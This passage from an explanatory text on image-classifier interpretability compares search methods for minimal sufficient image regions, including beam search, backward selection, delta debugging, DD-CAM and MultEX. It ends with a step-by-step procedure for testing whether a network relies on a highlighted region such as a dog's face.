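Comparing networks on the same photographs removes only part of this effect. If one network relies on many small details and another on a single large region of the same total area, the small details cross more grid lines. The gap in MSE size between Swin-T and ResNet50 is only about 0.7 patches with either baseline, so the effect could account for part of it. Shifting the grid by half a patch is an easy way to check.

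### Why no search can promise to find everything

Beam search missed CD in the worked example because of where it started. But even a much better search isn't guaranteed to find every MSE in a reasonable time. If revealing more of an image never lowers the network's confidence, the list of MSEs can be written as a logical formula such as "(A and C) or (C and D) or (A and B and D)". Shitole and colleagues point out that the number of yes-or-no tests needed to recover such formulas in general grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

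For example, suppose 48 patches form 24 pairs, and any complete pair is sufficient. One more MSE is hidden and contains exactly one patch from each pair. Testing a set that includes a complete pair always gives "yes", whichever patches the hidden MSE contains. Testing any other set can check at most one of the $2^{24}$ possible hidden MSEs. Finding the right one can therefore take nearly 17 million tests, even though the image has only 25 MSEs.

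Real networks are unlikely to be this awkward. But when a search stops finding new MSEs, there may still be others outside the places it was set up to look.

### Searches that start from the whole image

Beam search starts from single patches and adds more. Other searches start with everything visible and remove what the network doesn't need, so they don't need a heatmap to choose a starting point.

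Sufficient input subsets, a method Carter and colleagues introduced in 2019, works by backward selection. *DD-CAM* describes the method as removing features one at a time until the confidence drops. In the usual form of backward selection, each step removes the feature whose removal lowers the confidence least. For the four patches in the worked search, if the confidence is 0.98 without B, 0.97 without A, 0.94 without D and 0.93 without C, the procedure removes B first. It then removes A from ACD, because CD still has a confidence of 0.95. Neither C nor D is enough alone, so it stops at CD, the set that beam search missed.

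One can look for a second, separate MSE by repeating backward selection on the remaining patches. Here these are A and B, which together reach a confidence of only 0.70, so backward selection misses AC and ABD, which beam search found. Removing a 7 by 7 grid patch by patch takes at most 1,225 runs of the network. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single patch makes it insufficient. This is the same as minimal only if adding patches never lowers the confidence.

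Delta debugging removes units in blocks. It splits the units in half and tests whether the prediction stays the same without one half. If so, it discards that half and starts again with the rest. If it can't discard either half, it tries smaller blocks, down to single units. *DD-CAM* gives an example with eight units, of which only 2 and 4 are needed. The procedure first discards units 5 to 8, then 1, then 3. For $M$ units, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to $M\log M$ in favourable cases and to $M^2$ in the worst case.

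The result depends on the order of the units. With the order A, B, C, D and the 90% rule, delta debugging discards AB and returns CD. With the order A, C, B, D, it can't discard AC because BD reaches only 0.45. It discards BD instead and returns AC. Each run gives one explanation, even if others exist.

In DD-CAM, the units are the feature maps of a CNN's last convolutional layer, or the patch features that enter a transformer's last block. The program sets the discarded units to zero and checks only whether the top class stays the same. It weights each remaining unit in the final heatmap by how much the class score drops without that unit.

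DD-CAM removes the model's internal features rather than parts of the photograph. This avoids leaving holes in the photograph, but it can't show that a visible part of the photograph would be enough for the model to make the same prediction. Each feature map covers the whole photograph, so a minimal set of feature maps isn't a set of image regions. In a transformer, each patch's features have mixed with those of other patches by the last block, so a retained patch may carry evidence from elsewhere.

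*DD-CAM* argues that zero is a natural baseline inside a network because it stands for an absent feature. This is reasonable for CNN features that ReLU often sets to zero anyway. It is less convincing for transformers, which don't normally produce patch features that are all zero. Nor does setting patches to zero take them out of the attention step, as the paper suggests, because attention still divides its weight among all the patches. Suppose ten retained patches each have an attention score of 2 and the other 186 have a score of 0. Ignoring the class token, the zeroed patches still receive

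$$\frac{186}{186+10e^2}\approx 72\%$$

of the weight, which dilutes the contribution of the retained ones.

The paper's guarantee of 1-minimality can also fail when units contribute independently to the class scores, as in ResNet-50, because DD-CAM then tests each unit only once. Suppose three units contribute 2, 3 and −4 to the top class's lead over its only rival, so that the lead is 1. Removing the first or the second unit changes the prediction, so DD-CAM keeps both. Removing the third doesn't, so DD-CAM discards it. Either of the remaining units would now be enough alone, but a single pass keeps both. The full procedure would remove one of them because it starts again after each removal.

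In tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks, DD-CAM's heatmaps beat seven related methods in 15 of 18 comparisons of faithfulness. On 1,000 chest X-rays, their overlap with the regions radiologists had marked was 45% higher than the best competing method's. These results suggest that removing unnecessary units gives better heatmaps, but the tests did not measure how many sufficient regions an image has.

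All these searches test a set with a particular baseline. Formal verification can go further and prove that no replacement of the hidden pixels within a stated range changes the class, so the result would not depend on one filling. But if the range is narrow, the "hidden" pixels must stay close to their original values, and the proof doesn't show that the visible pixels would be enough alone. Proofs also require a lot of computation for large networks.

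### Whether images have several sufficient regions

| Search | How it proceeds | What each result guarantees | Results per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Adds patches, guided by a heatmap | The set reaches 90% of the full confidence | Several |
| Backward selection | Removes the least costly patch each time | No single patch is removable | Several, if repeated on the remainder |
| Delta debugging | Removes blocks, then smaller ones | No single unit is removable, in the full procedure | One |
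| MultEX | Grows randomly placed circles | The region reaches the chosen confidence | Several |

Chockler and colleagues provide the best independent evidence. Using MultEX, which ranks pixels in its own way and has no fixed grid, they found a second separate region more often than with beam search. The claim that many photographs contain several sufficient regions therefore doesn't depend on the heatmap or grid that Shitole and colleagues used.

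It still depends on hiding the rest of the image and measuring confidence, and both tools do this. The superpixel version of beam search checks the effect of the grid more than it independently confirms the claim. DD-CAM and the ReX comparison of 15 networks use only one set per image, so neither can confirm the claim.

The number of sufficient regions is much less certain. Beam search finds about 1.5 to 1.9 non-overlapping minimal sufficient explanations (MSEs) per image, but 7 to 18 when similar ones are counted separately. Even the 7 to 18 range includes two different results for the same ResNet50 design with the same baseline.

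### A procedure for checking a heatmap finding

Suppose a heatmap highlights the face in most photographs of pomeranians, and a researcher concludes that the network relies on the face. The search can test that conclusion only after the researcher defines "relies on". Each definition needs a different search, and a different result would count against it. The percentages below are examples and should be chosen to suit the use.

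| Claim | Search | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The face is enough | Show only the face patches | They fall short of 90% of the full confidence in more than 20% of photographs |
| The face is necessary | Hide the face and search the other patches | An MSE exists without the face in more than 10% of photographs |
| Network A uses more of the dog than network B | Search both with the same rankings | The order reverses with another baseline, ranking or grid |

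1. Before running anything, write down the claim, the photographs, the region that counts as the face, and the result that would count against the claim. Mark the region by hand, because a region taken from the heatmap would make the test partly circular.

2. Choose at least two baselines, such as grey and blur, and run the network on an image that consists only of the baseline. If its confidence in "pomeranian" isn't close to zero, the baseline still contains evidence and is unsuitable. Then cover some patches of lawn with the same filling. A large loss of confidence there means that the network reacts to the filling itself.

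3. Run the search with several rankings of the patches. One can come from the heatmap under test, another from the same heatmap in reverse order, and the rest should be random. If the claim compares networks, use the same random rankings for each. Add a backward selection, which needs no ranking.

4. Repeat the search after shifting the grid by half a patch.

5. Test every MSE by removing each of its patches in turn. Then show it to the network with the baseline that the search didn't use. Count it as evidence for or against the claim only if it is sufficient with both baselines and the top class stays the same.

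6. Report the results for each setting separately. An average over settings would hide a reversal such as the one between Swin-T and ResNet50.

The claim that the face is enough is the easiest to check, because it needs only one run per photograph and baseline. Showing that the face is necessary is hardest, because it depends on finding no MSE without the face. With one random ranking, a search of width 5 has a 5.5% chance of being able to reach a given two-patch MSE on the full grid. With 53 random rankings, the chance that at least one search could reach it is 95%, although the beam might still drop it along the way. A researcher who tried four rankings and found no MSE without the face should therefore report the number of failed searches rather than claim that the face is necessary.

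The computing time is manageable for a small sample. Shitole and colleagues report about 15 seconds per image for a beam width of 5 on one graphics processor. Each photograph needs 16 searches, one for each combination of four rankings, two baselines and two grid positions, which would take about four minutes. A sample of 200 photographs would take about 13 hours.
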